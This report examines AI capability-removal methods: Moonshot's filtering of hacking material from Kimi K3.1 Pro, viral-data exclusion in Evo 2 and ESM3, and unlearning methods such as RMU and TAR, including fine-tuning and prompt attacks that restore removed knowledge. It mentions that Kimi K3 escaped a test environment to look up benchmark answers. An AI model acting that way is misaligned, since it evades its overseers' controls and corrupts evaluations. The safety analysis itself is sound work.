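- After filtering, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks.
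- Software then checks at least a tenth of the corpus, and at least 98% must pass.

The 31 risks begin with eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as subversion and harm to the national image. The rest cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. A terrorist manual would fail a check for these risks, but most of the text that matters for CBRN misuse is ordinary published science and would pass.

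The tolerances are also too loose for this purpose. The light filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents but still had a clear effect on the model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Even if the Chinese standard counted all of those documents as violations, a developer could leave them in and meet both the 96% and the 98% requirement. A limit of a few percent makes sense for controlling how often a chatbot says something forbidden, but much less for rare technical knowledge, because the first few documents that slip through do the most damage.

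Chinese guidance does cover weapons, but in less binding form. The 2024 TC260 document asks providers to pay attention to the danger that people will use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but sets no test for it. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, recommends that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. This is an unusually direct official endorsement of filtering. A 2025 revision adds that a model can combine the basic theory it learned in training with material it retrieves later, which is the main weakness of filtering. The framework is voluntary and does not say how developers should separate sensitive data from the rest of science.

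### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released it in its apps and API the same day. Moonshot focused on hacking, not biology, although K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had the highest VCT score of the four open models Meta compared.

Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew, although no one had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that security material was scattered through the general mid-training data and that security tasks were included in reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming and debugging tasks.

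Filtering reinforcement-learning tasks deprives a model of practice, whereas the filtering in the earlier experiments removed documents containing facts. A model that has read about a type of software flaw may still be poor at the long process of trial and error needed to turn it into a working attack. Models increasingly learn to persist through that process by reinforcement learning, so a developer that filters only text could leave the larger source of hacking skill in place.

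To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a version trained the same way but without the removal. It tested both on xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, lists the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, among the targets. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then had to write an exploit, run code of its choosing in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string, with the software's normal defences switched on.

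This test is much more practical than WMDP because it checks whether an exploit works. It is still easier than a real attack, because the model was told that a flaw existed, was given a hint about it, and had three attempts with no tight limit on time or length. Antipov warns against reading 81% as the share of arbitrary programs that Kimi could break into.

### A tenth of the score, or twice the failures

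Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model:

| Model | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Nobody writes a working exploit by guessing, so chance is effectively zero and the above-chance reduction is simple:

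r = (90.5 − 81.0) / 90.5 = 0.105

The removal lowered the score by about a tenth. That is much less than the drop of a third from Anthropic's filter or of half from the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance*, though those were knowledge tests of much weaker models. Because the score was close to the maximum, this small drop doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

Neither description gives much information about the change in risk since the previous release. K3.1 Pro as released solved nearly two and a half times as many tasks as K3, a gain of 47.7 percentage points. Without the removal, the new training would have added 57.2 points, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase.

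Extra attempts might make up for the removal. Suppose, unrealistically, that every task is equally hard and that a single attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of success within three attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)³

The chance of solving a task in one attempt, p, is about 0.54 for the unfiltered version, 0.43 for the released model and 0.13 for K3. At 0.43, the released model would solve 89% of the tasks with four attempts and 94% with five, so one or two more attempts would close the gap with the unfiltered version. In practice, tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may fail a few however often it tries. But someone probing their own copy of a program can make many attempts.

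### Perhaps only two tasks

The test probably had 21 tasks, or a small multiple of 21, because all four scores in the table match fractions of 21. Seven out of 21 is 33.3%, 17 is 81.0%, 18 is 85.7% and 19 is 90.5%. Larger totals could give the same rounded figures, but no smaller total does, and four scores would rarely all fit by chance.

If it had 21, the model failed four tasks after the removal, up from two before. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much, so the comparison would be weak evidence that the removal had any effect, and very weak evidence of the effect's size. The rise from K3's seven tasks to 17 is far too large to explain by variation between runs.

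Roughly this kind of effect is still plausible, since a model trained on a skill should be better at it than one that wasn't. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters story, noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified the results. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they can't check the 90.5% because Moonshot published only the filtered version. Without that figure, the 81.0% is a high score that doesn't show whether filtering reduced the model's ability.

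### Starting from K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, with much more computation used for post-training, which covered hundreds of subject areas at once. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) adds that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers, which relate different parts of a text to one another, with a kind that needs less computation. Such a change usually requires further training on general text, which may be where Moonshot used the mid-training data.

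This limits what the removal could achieve. K3 had already been trained on whatever security material was in its pretraining data, and K3.1 Pro inherited the resulting knowledge. Moonshot avoided adding to that knowledge or giving the model more practice in using it, but did not delete it. The extent of that knowledge is hard to establish because Moonshot's model card does not disclose the pretraining datasets, according to NVIDIA, which also hosts K3.

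The unfiltered version in the comparison inherited the same knowledge, so the 9.5 points measure only the effect of filtering the later training stages, not of removing security text from the beginning. Rathi and Radford found that starting a filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, and Moonshot started only after K3's pretraining was complete. The small effect is therefore fairly good evidence that filtering for hacking doesn't do much this late, but it is a poor reason to conclude that such filtering can't work.

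K3's weights had also been public since 27 July, three months before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Even a perfect filter on K3.1 Pro could not have removed the knowledge from the copies of K3 already released. But to match K3.1 Pro's skill, an attacker who started from K3 would have to reproduce much of Moonshot's reinforcement learning, which produced most of the improvement.

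### Why general coding skill carries over

Moonshot attributes the high remaining score to general programming, finding bugs and carrying out long series of actions, which it says all improve a model's hacking even after its developer stops training it to hack. The scores fit this explanation well, since the model gained at least 47 points on exploits after Moonshot removed the security material.

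OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss help explain why. That model failed at hacking mostly because of poor working habits, such as giving up too early, and training a model to finish long programming jobs corrects these faults. Debugging overlaps with hacking even more directly, because a programmer fixing a memory error has to work out what triggers it and what happens next, and an attacker has to do the same before exploiting it.

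A developer can remove virology knowledge from a model and still keep most of what its users want, but it would have to remove programming to remove the general basis of hacking skill. Roland and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their much smaller GRAM models, where removal worked far less well for cybersecurity than for an unusual programming language.

Moonshot was unwilling to give up programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The released model is therefore strong at programming, but the unfiltered version's score on the same test would be needed to tell whether the removal weakened it. Any loss would be more likely in defensive security than in general coding, because finding flaws to fix them takes much the same skills as exploiting them. Moonshot promotes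 defensive use, arguing that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

### The "absolute frontier"

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", meaning the best that any model can do, open or closed. It did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro safe. According to Maier, the company said that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that the capability should spread gradually.

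Under this principle, the limit rises as closed models improve, so Moonshot can let each new open model do more. The removal delays hazardous capabilities but doesn't permanently prevent them, and a company that follows the rule needs only enough filtering to stay a few months behind closed models.

A delay has some value because defenders can use the closed models during those months to find and fix the flaws that attackers will later look for with the open ones. But equal capability doesn't mean equal risk, since a capability that was tolerable in a monitored service in July may be less so in a file that anyone can modify in November. Maier also points out that Moonshot's comparison with closed models relied on its own internal test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run an independent one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the model about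 level with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, which fits the gap of at least three months that Moonshot described.

The removal did change how K3.1 Pro compared with other open models. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, but the released version scored below it. If the test had 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro went from one task ahead to one task behind. Moonshot could then say that a rival's open model was already better at these tasks. Meta made a similar argument for Muse Glimmer, but Moonshot had given up some of its model's capability to be able to make it.

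### Putting the ability back

Moonshot's claim applies to the model as released. Antipov writes that it is unknown how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot weakened, and that the company has offered no independent evidence that the method is durable. For an open-weight model, this is the most important gap in the disclosure. A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues had shown how a developer could fill that gap, when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking before releasing it and published the scores.

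The removal may well be fragile. *Deep Ignorance* suggested that attackers would struggle most to assemble the right biology papers and tell good ones from bad. Descriptions of software flaws, by contrast, are public and plentiful because defenders need them, and a computer can check whether an attack works without an expert to judge it. The model also has K3's knowledge and the general skill that accounts for most of its score, and lacks only some practice. An attacker could even skip further training and let the model look up what it needs.

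The size of Moonshot's model may be a bigger obstacle to misuse than its filter. 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and about 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Training a model this large also takes a large cluster of specialised chips. These requirements rule out most criminals for now, but not governments or well-funded groups. People who only want to use the model can rent access from any company that hosts it.

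### The November release

Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication the next day. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence written specifically for it. A licence can give Moonshot grounds to object to a use of the model, but it can't prevent that use.

The company appears to have used the filtered model in both its hosted service and its open release. It could have kept an unfiltered version on its own servers, where it can monitor use, and offered it to vetted security firms, much as O'Brien suggested for biology. But maintaining a second model of this size would be expensive, and if the removal really lowered one score by only a tenth, few customers would pay for the difference.

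### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

Moonshot had reasons beyond caution to publicise what it had done. In October, shortly before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The draft, which was open for public comment, cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems. AsiaOne does not report whether the controls would cover a general-purpose model. If officials treated publishing weights as an export, a model that solves four-fifths of a set of exploit tasks could be hard to classify, and a company that had removed the model's security training would find it easier to argue that it had not built a hacking tool.

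The draft alone probably did not prompt the removal. Moonshot had to clean the data before training on it, and a project of this size takes longer than the week or so between the two announcements. The company may have known about the draft in advance, or may have been responding to the same concerns as the government.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. K3 attracted more attention in August when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Governments had also begun testing Moonshot's models for hacking ability, and NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 scored 32% on a separate exploit benchmark. Moonshot could expect officials to run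 similar tests on K3's successor, so it had good reason to publish its own account first.

Competition gave Moonshot a reason not to filter more strictly. The company sells a coding model, and according to 问舟, K3.1 Pro became the top open-weight model on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions. Moonshot removed material labelled as security late in training and left ordinary code alone, which let it show restraint with little risk to that position. A stricter filter would have required retraining the base model and might have weakened its programming skill, while DeepSeek's model, which was better at writing exploits, would have remained available to anyone.

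## Evo 2 and ESM3: biological models trained without viral sequences

Moonshot began filtering only after pretraining and had to decide which text and tasks counted as security material. The developers of two biological models filtered from the start and could sort their data more easily, because public databases label most genetic and protein sequences with the organism they came from. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The company EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3-open without most viral proteins. Both models predict the excluded sequences poorly. But outside researchers have restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by fine-tuning it, and doing the same for a set of similar protein models cost less than $80.

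### Language models for DNA and proteins

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, called nucleotides, and a protein is a string of about 20 kinds of amino acid. Evo 2 learns by predicting the next nucleotide, much as a text model predicts the next word. ESM3 learns by filling in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and a description of its function. Evolution tends to eliminate mutations that break a protein, so a model that predicts natural sequences well learns something about which mutations a protein can tolerate. Scientists use such models to design new proteins and to judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease.

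Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes. Arc published the weights, code and data. EvolutionaryScale was more cautious with its largest ESM3 model, which has 98 billion parameters, and released the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version instead.

Refusal training makes little sense for these models because a user enters a sequence and gets back a score or another sequence, with no conversation in which to decline a request. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor use either, so the remaining option is to exclude hazardous data from training. EvolutionaryScale also had a scientific reason to expect exclusion to work, since earlier research had found that a protein model's performance on a protein depends closely on how many similar sequences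 were in its training data.

### What the developers removed

Arc excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. It kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Arc said it wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease.

The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes two lists of proteins that EvolutionaryScale wanted to exclude from its training data. One had about four million viral sequences. The other covered organisms on the US government's list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins it regulates most tightly, and added 147,000 non-viral sequences and 40,000 viral ones. The company then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched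 either list. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports 2.78 billion natural proteins, so the filter removed roughly 0.4%.

Users can also prompt ESM3 with keywords describing a protein's function. The company deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords because they were linked to viruses or toxins.

### How the filtered models score on viruses

The usual test uses laboratory experiments that measure the effects of many mutations in one protein. The model ranks the same mutations from harmless to damaging, and researchers calculate the rank correlation between its ranking and the measured effects. A score of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the model's ranking is no better than chance.

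EvolutionaryScale did something that few language-model developers have done and trained an unfiltered twin with the same amount of computation:

| Test | Unfiltered twin | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins (1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filtered model's score on viral mutations was 39% lower than its twin's, on a scale where chance is zero. The loss is arguably larger, because a simple table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in nature, which contains no information about any particular virus, matches the filtered model's score of about 0.17. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the filtered model contains essentially no information about how these viral protein families evolved. Structure prediction suffered much less, presumably because viral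 proteins fold according to the same physics as all others.

Arc Institute's evidence is less direct, because it compares Evo 2's performance on excluded viruses with its performance on other sequences rather than with an unfiltered model. Arc's *Evo 2*, an update from March 2026, reports that the exclusion weakened predictions about human viruses, and that the results were "effectively random" when testers tried to get the model to generate proteins from pathogenic viruses. At launch, Arc said it had ensured that the model would not give productive answers about these pathogens. That may be true of the model as released, but Arc cannot ensure it for a model that anybody can retrain.

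### Two attempts to restore the missing knowledge

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and held out another 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophage sequences. They withheld their code and some details of the method because of the risk of misuse.

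The first measure was perplexity, where lower is better and guessing evenly among four nucleotides gives 4. On the 12 unseen viruses, the original model scored 3.83, barely better than guessing. The bacteriophage version scored 3.73 and the human-virus version 3.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the 110 viruses used in training, perplexity fell to 2.16, but much of that drop could be memorisation.

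The second test measured how well the model identified mutations in a Covid-19 virus protein that help the virus evade antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen evasive mutation above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The original and the bacteriophage version scored about 0.5, the human-virus version scored 0.59, and a specialised prediction tool scored 0.8.

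This is evidence that fine-tuning recovered the ability, but only weakly. Existing software could already do this task better than the fine-tuned model, though Black and colleagues note that one general model might be useful for many other tasks. They did not test whether the model could generate viral sequences. Limited computing power also forced them to shorten the stretch of DNA it reads at once, which may have reduced its performance.

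Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the same version of Evo 2 on 16 sets of mutation experiments in human viruses. Its average correlation with the laboratory results was 0.034. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.164 in 28.9 hours on one H100 chip, or about $115 at $4 an hour.

Fine-tuning Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses also taught it about a species left out of the group. After less than an hour of computing, it predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. When the fine-tuning data excluded a whole genus, the next level up in the classification, perplexity fell by about 20% in one case and hardly at all in another. A filter that excludes only a few dangerous species would therefore give little protection, while a broad one like Arc's at least forces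 an attacker to supply relatives of the virus in question.

The more troubling result involved no fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, using a small set of laboratory measurements, and it predicted the effects of other mutations with a correlation of 0.159. When they repeated this with a Llama text model that had no training on DNA sequences, the correlation works out to about 0.10, so most of the signal seems to have come from the measurements themselves. Evo 2 did contribute something, perhaps from general rules that apply to all genes, so Wei and colleagues are only partly right to infer that it already held the knowledge in latent form.

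The correlations remained modest, and Wei and colleagues write that the model's current capabilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

### The missing twin

Neither study can measure what fraction of the lost ability was recovered, because that would require an otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data. Arc has not released one, and doing so would defeat the purpose of the filter. Outsiders could hardly train their own, since Arc used more than 2,000 H100 chips for several months.

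Wei and colleagues used ESM-2, an older protein model whose training data included viruses, as a stand-in for an unfiltered Evo 2. After fine-tuning, Evo 2 came close to ESM-2's score. But ESM-2 processes amino acid sequences rather than DNA, has a different design and is relatively weak on viruses for a protein model. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have scored about the same as ESM-2, or it might have scored much higher, in which case fine-tuning recovered only a small part of what the filter had removed.

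### Twenty-three protein models

Researchers at the University of Oxford, SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere avoided this problem by training all their models themselves. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, they trained filtered and unfiltered models with the ESM-2 design at each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens.

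The study tested four filters. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the corpus. The second covered all viruses that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), similar to Arc's filter, and the third covered all viruses (0.88%). The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones (4.8% in total). At 3 billion parameters, the study used only the two broadest filters, so it has 23 models rather than 25.

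The table shows how much the third filter lowered the correlation on viral mutations, and what it cost to bring models with the broadest filter back to their twins' level. The costs assume $4 per H100 hour.

| Parameters | Drop in viral mutation score | Cost to restore viral sequence prediction | Cost to restore mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Not significant | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
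| 150 million | Not significant | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models kept improving on viral mutations, while the filtered ones mostly did not. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. The gap on viral mutations was still widening when training stopped, at less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2, so longer training would probably have increased it.

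Broader filters worked better, but with steeply diminishing returns. In 650-million-parameter models, the narrowest filter raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 11%. The broadest removed 42 times as many sequences but raised perplexity by only about 17%. None of the filters much changed performance on non-viral proteins.

These averages hide large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the extra error in sequence prediction at the largest size. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the mutation score had fallen. For the influenza family, the drop was only 0.018. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more knowledge to remove there. A developer that looked only at the average might think filtering had protected against influenza, when even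 the unfiltered models knew little about it.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins undid nearly all of this. The largest model needed at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of what it had originally trained on. Scores on some individual virus tests stayed below the twin's, and performance on non-viral proteins fell slightly. Larger models took more computation to fine-tune, both because they needed more tokens and because each token takes more computation in a larger model. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in text models, relative to the length of the original training. The researchers suggest that the computation required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though the models would have to be very much larger before it deterred anyone with a research budget.

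Training the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral mutations, which the filter allows, raised its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap with its unfiltered twin, although the twin also improved when given the same training.

The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design. They also measured only predictions about proteins, and there is no established method for estimating the ability to cause harm from those predictions.

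### What virologists lose

The filters hardly affect most biologists, since viral proteins are a small part of the data. Arc's decision to keep bacteriophages in the training data also preserved a promising medical use, because these viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. Its researchers adapted Evo 2 to design new bacteriophages, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested could multiply and suppress the intended bacteria.

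The loss is more serious for people who study human viruses. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier, unfiltered ESM model to flag all 16 Covid-19 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them, and that others used such models to improve antibodies. Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting viral capabilities could also slow vaccine design, where speed matters most in a pandemic.

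The filter's weakness limits the harm to legitimate research, because a virologist can restore the missing knowledge as easily as an attacker can. BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned their model on Covid-19 proteins anyway, so they might have managed with a filtered one. But a laboratory without machine-learning staff will probably use a filtered model as released, with no indication that its predictions about a virus are little better than those from a generic table.

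Some virologists have built their own models trained on viruses. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces one, LucaVirus, and cites biosafety limits as one reason general models have been of limited use in virology. The developers of another, Protein Set Transformer, judged that it posed little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Each such release makes the exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3-open matter less.

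The ESM family may have moved away from filtering. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESM Cambrian, a newer set of open-weight protein models with up to 6 billion parameters. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* lists the training data sources and describes a general safety assessment before release, but does not mention removing viral sequences.

### Public databases

O'Brien and colleagues expected that anyone trying to undo a filter on a language model would struggle to find enough good text. The data needed to do this to a biological model is easy to find, because scientists deposit viral sequences in public databases so that others can track outbreaks and develop tests. Anyone can identify these sequences using the same labels that let developers remove them accurately. For this reason, the October study left the cost of collecting data out of its estimates.

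An attacker would still need to know how to fine-tune a biological model and what to do with its output. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, therefore describes filtering out viral sequences as slowing or deterring adversaries rather than blocking them. It adds that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that write and run code are reducing the need for that skill.

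When only some viral families were removed from the training data in the October study, the 650-million-parameter models got worse mainly at those families, so they had learned little about them from the remaining data. This supports controlling data as well as models, because restricting access to sensitive sequences could limit what future models learn. It would only work for sequences that nobody has published yet.

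## Why unlearning has rarely shipped in flagship models

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open had to decide what to exclude before they trained their models, whereas unlearning lets a developer decide afterwards. The developer adjusts a trained model's weights, sometimes for only a few hundred steps, using one sample of text that covers the knowledge to remove and another that covers the knowledge to keep. The developer doesn't have to search trillions of tokens for hazardous documents or repeat pretraining.

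Researchers first proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says unlearning might also remove a model's ability to help with explosives, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but warns that the methods often fail and can damage other knowledge. Later experiments confirmed both problems. No major developer is publicly known to have applied unlearning to a flagship model.

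### How RMU works

Most later studies compare their methods with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP in March 2024. RMU changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token and passes to the next. It trains the model to produce large, meaningless activations that later layers can't use when it processes hazardous text.

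The developer first chooses a layer, usually an early one, and a random direction u, which stays fixed. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The model reads hazardous text. The forget loss measures how far its activations at the chosen layer are from c·u, where c sets the size of the signal.
2. The model and a frozen copy of the original both read ordinary text. The retain loss measures how far apart their activations are.
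3. The training procedure adjusts the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the combined loss.

If h_new(t) and h_old(t) are the activations of the changed model and the frozen copy on token t, the losses are:

forget loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

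A larger α protects ordinary text more strongly. The direction u can be random because the method's effect depends mostly on the size of the signal. An earlier version steered activations towards those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations larger.

For biology, the hazardous text was the papers used to write the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better without it because training on text so close to the hazardous subject restored knowledge the model was meant to forget. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

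### The original scores

The table shows scores in percent before and after RMU for two open-weight models. The last four rows are from MMLU, the general knowledge test.

| Test | Yi-34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cyber | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
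| Virology | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

On biology, RMU removed about 89% of Yi's advantage over random guessing. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the advantage on the same test, though from a much weaker model. RMU also far outperformed earlier unlearning methods, one of which lowered the biology score of a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, by only four points while reducing its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

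The overall MMLU score fell by only one or two points, but Yi's virology score fell below chance, and its margin above chance in computer security shrank by almost two-thirds.

RMU also did well against the first attacks. Li and colleagues tried to read the unlearned answers from the models' internal activity and did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi model, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, they tried the search on only one question from each subject.

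### How quickly the knowledge returns

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the unlearned knowledge. They suspected that RMU, which changes only three layers, hides knowledge more than it removes it. But they considered fine-tuning attacks outside their threat model, because they had designed RMU mainly for companies that host their own models and can apply unlearning just before deployment.

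Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that an attacker needed little fine-tuning to undo unlearning. They attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and a version they had trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The unmodified Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

| Attack | RMU | Refusal training |
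|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 57.0 |
| Altering internal activity | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 53.9 | 49.0 |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model expert virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU was also no harder to undo than refusal training, though it did less harm to general ability. The RMU model scored 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 49.7% for the refusal-trained model.

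The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues call "unrelated" came from the text that unlearning was meant to preserve, which includes general biology. This may explain why *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a different result for a related family of methods. A few samples related to the forgotten subject fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. Fine-tuning on biology also restored cybersecurity knowledge, which suggests that unlearning had hidden both subjects in much the same way.

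Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a cleaner test. They argue that a fact is gone only if the weights would look the same had the fact been different. For example, nothing in the weights should depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. In the notation of information theory, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ) must be zero:

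I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They had a model unlearn 785 facts, such as the years of historical events, chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Any improvement on those 157 would have to come from knowledge already in the weights.

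Researchers tried RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models, once fine-tuned, reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same fine-tuning. Most of the supposedly erased knowledge was therefore still there, although the 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 65% on a four-option test, 88% of that would be 57%, or about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

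The GRAM experiments found the same weakness in another unlearning method, and O'Brien and colleagues found it in circuit breaking.

### Training against the attacker

A developer can try to make unlearning last by simulating the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called their version of this TAR. They started with a model that already had a simple safeguard, fine-tuned a temporary copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, and checked how much it had learned. They then changed the original so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeated the process 750 times:

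minimise λ₁ × (attacker's success after fine-tuning) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured the attacker's success. When they tried to make the attacked copy predict hazardous text badly, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the copy then recovered. Aiming instead to keep the copy uncertain about the next word worked much better.

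They then tested Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With RMU, the attacks raised the average biology score from 31.2% to 64.9%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. With TAR, they raised it only from 28.1% to 35.2%. But TAR also lowered the score on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, which erased 30% of the model's lead over random guessing. When TAR was applied to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the average loss on unrelated subjects was 10.6 points. A developer competing as closely on benchmarks as Moonshot AI would have trouble accepting a loss this large.

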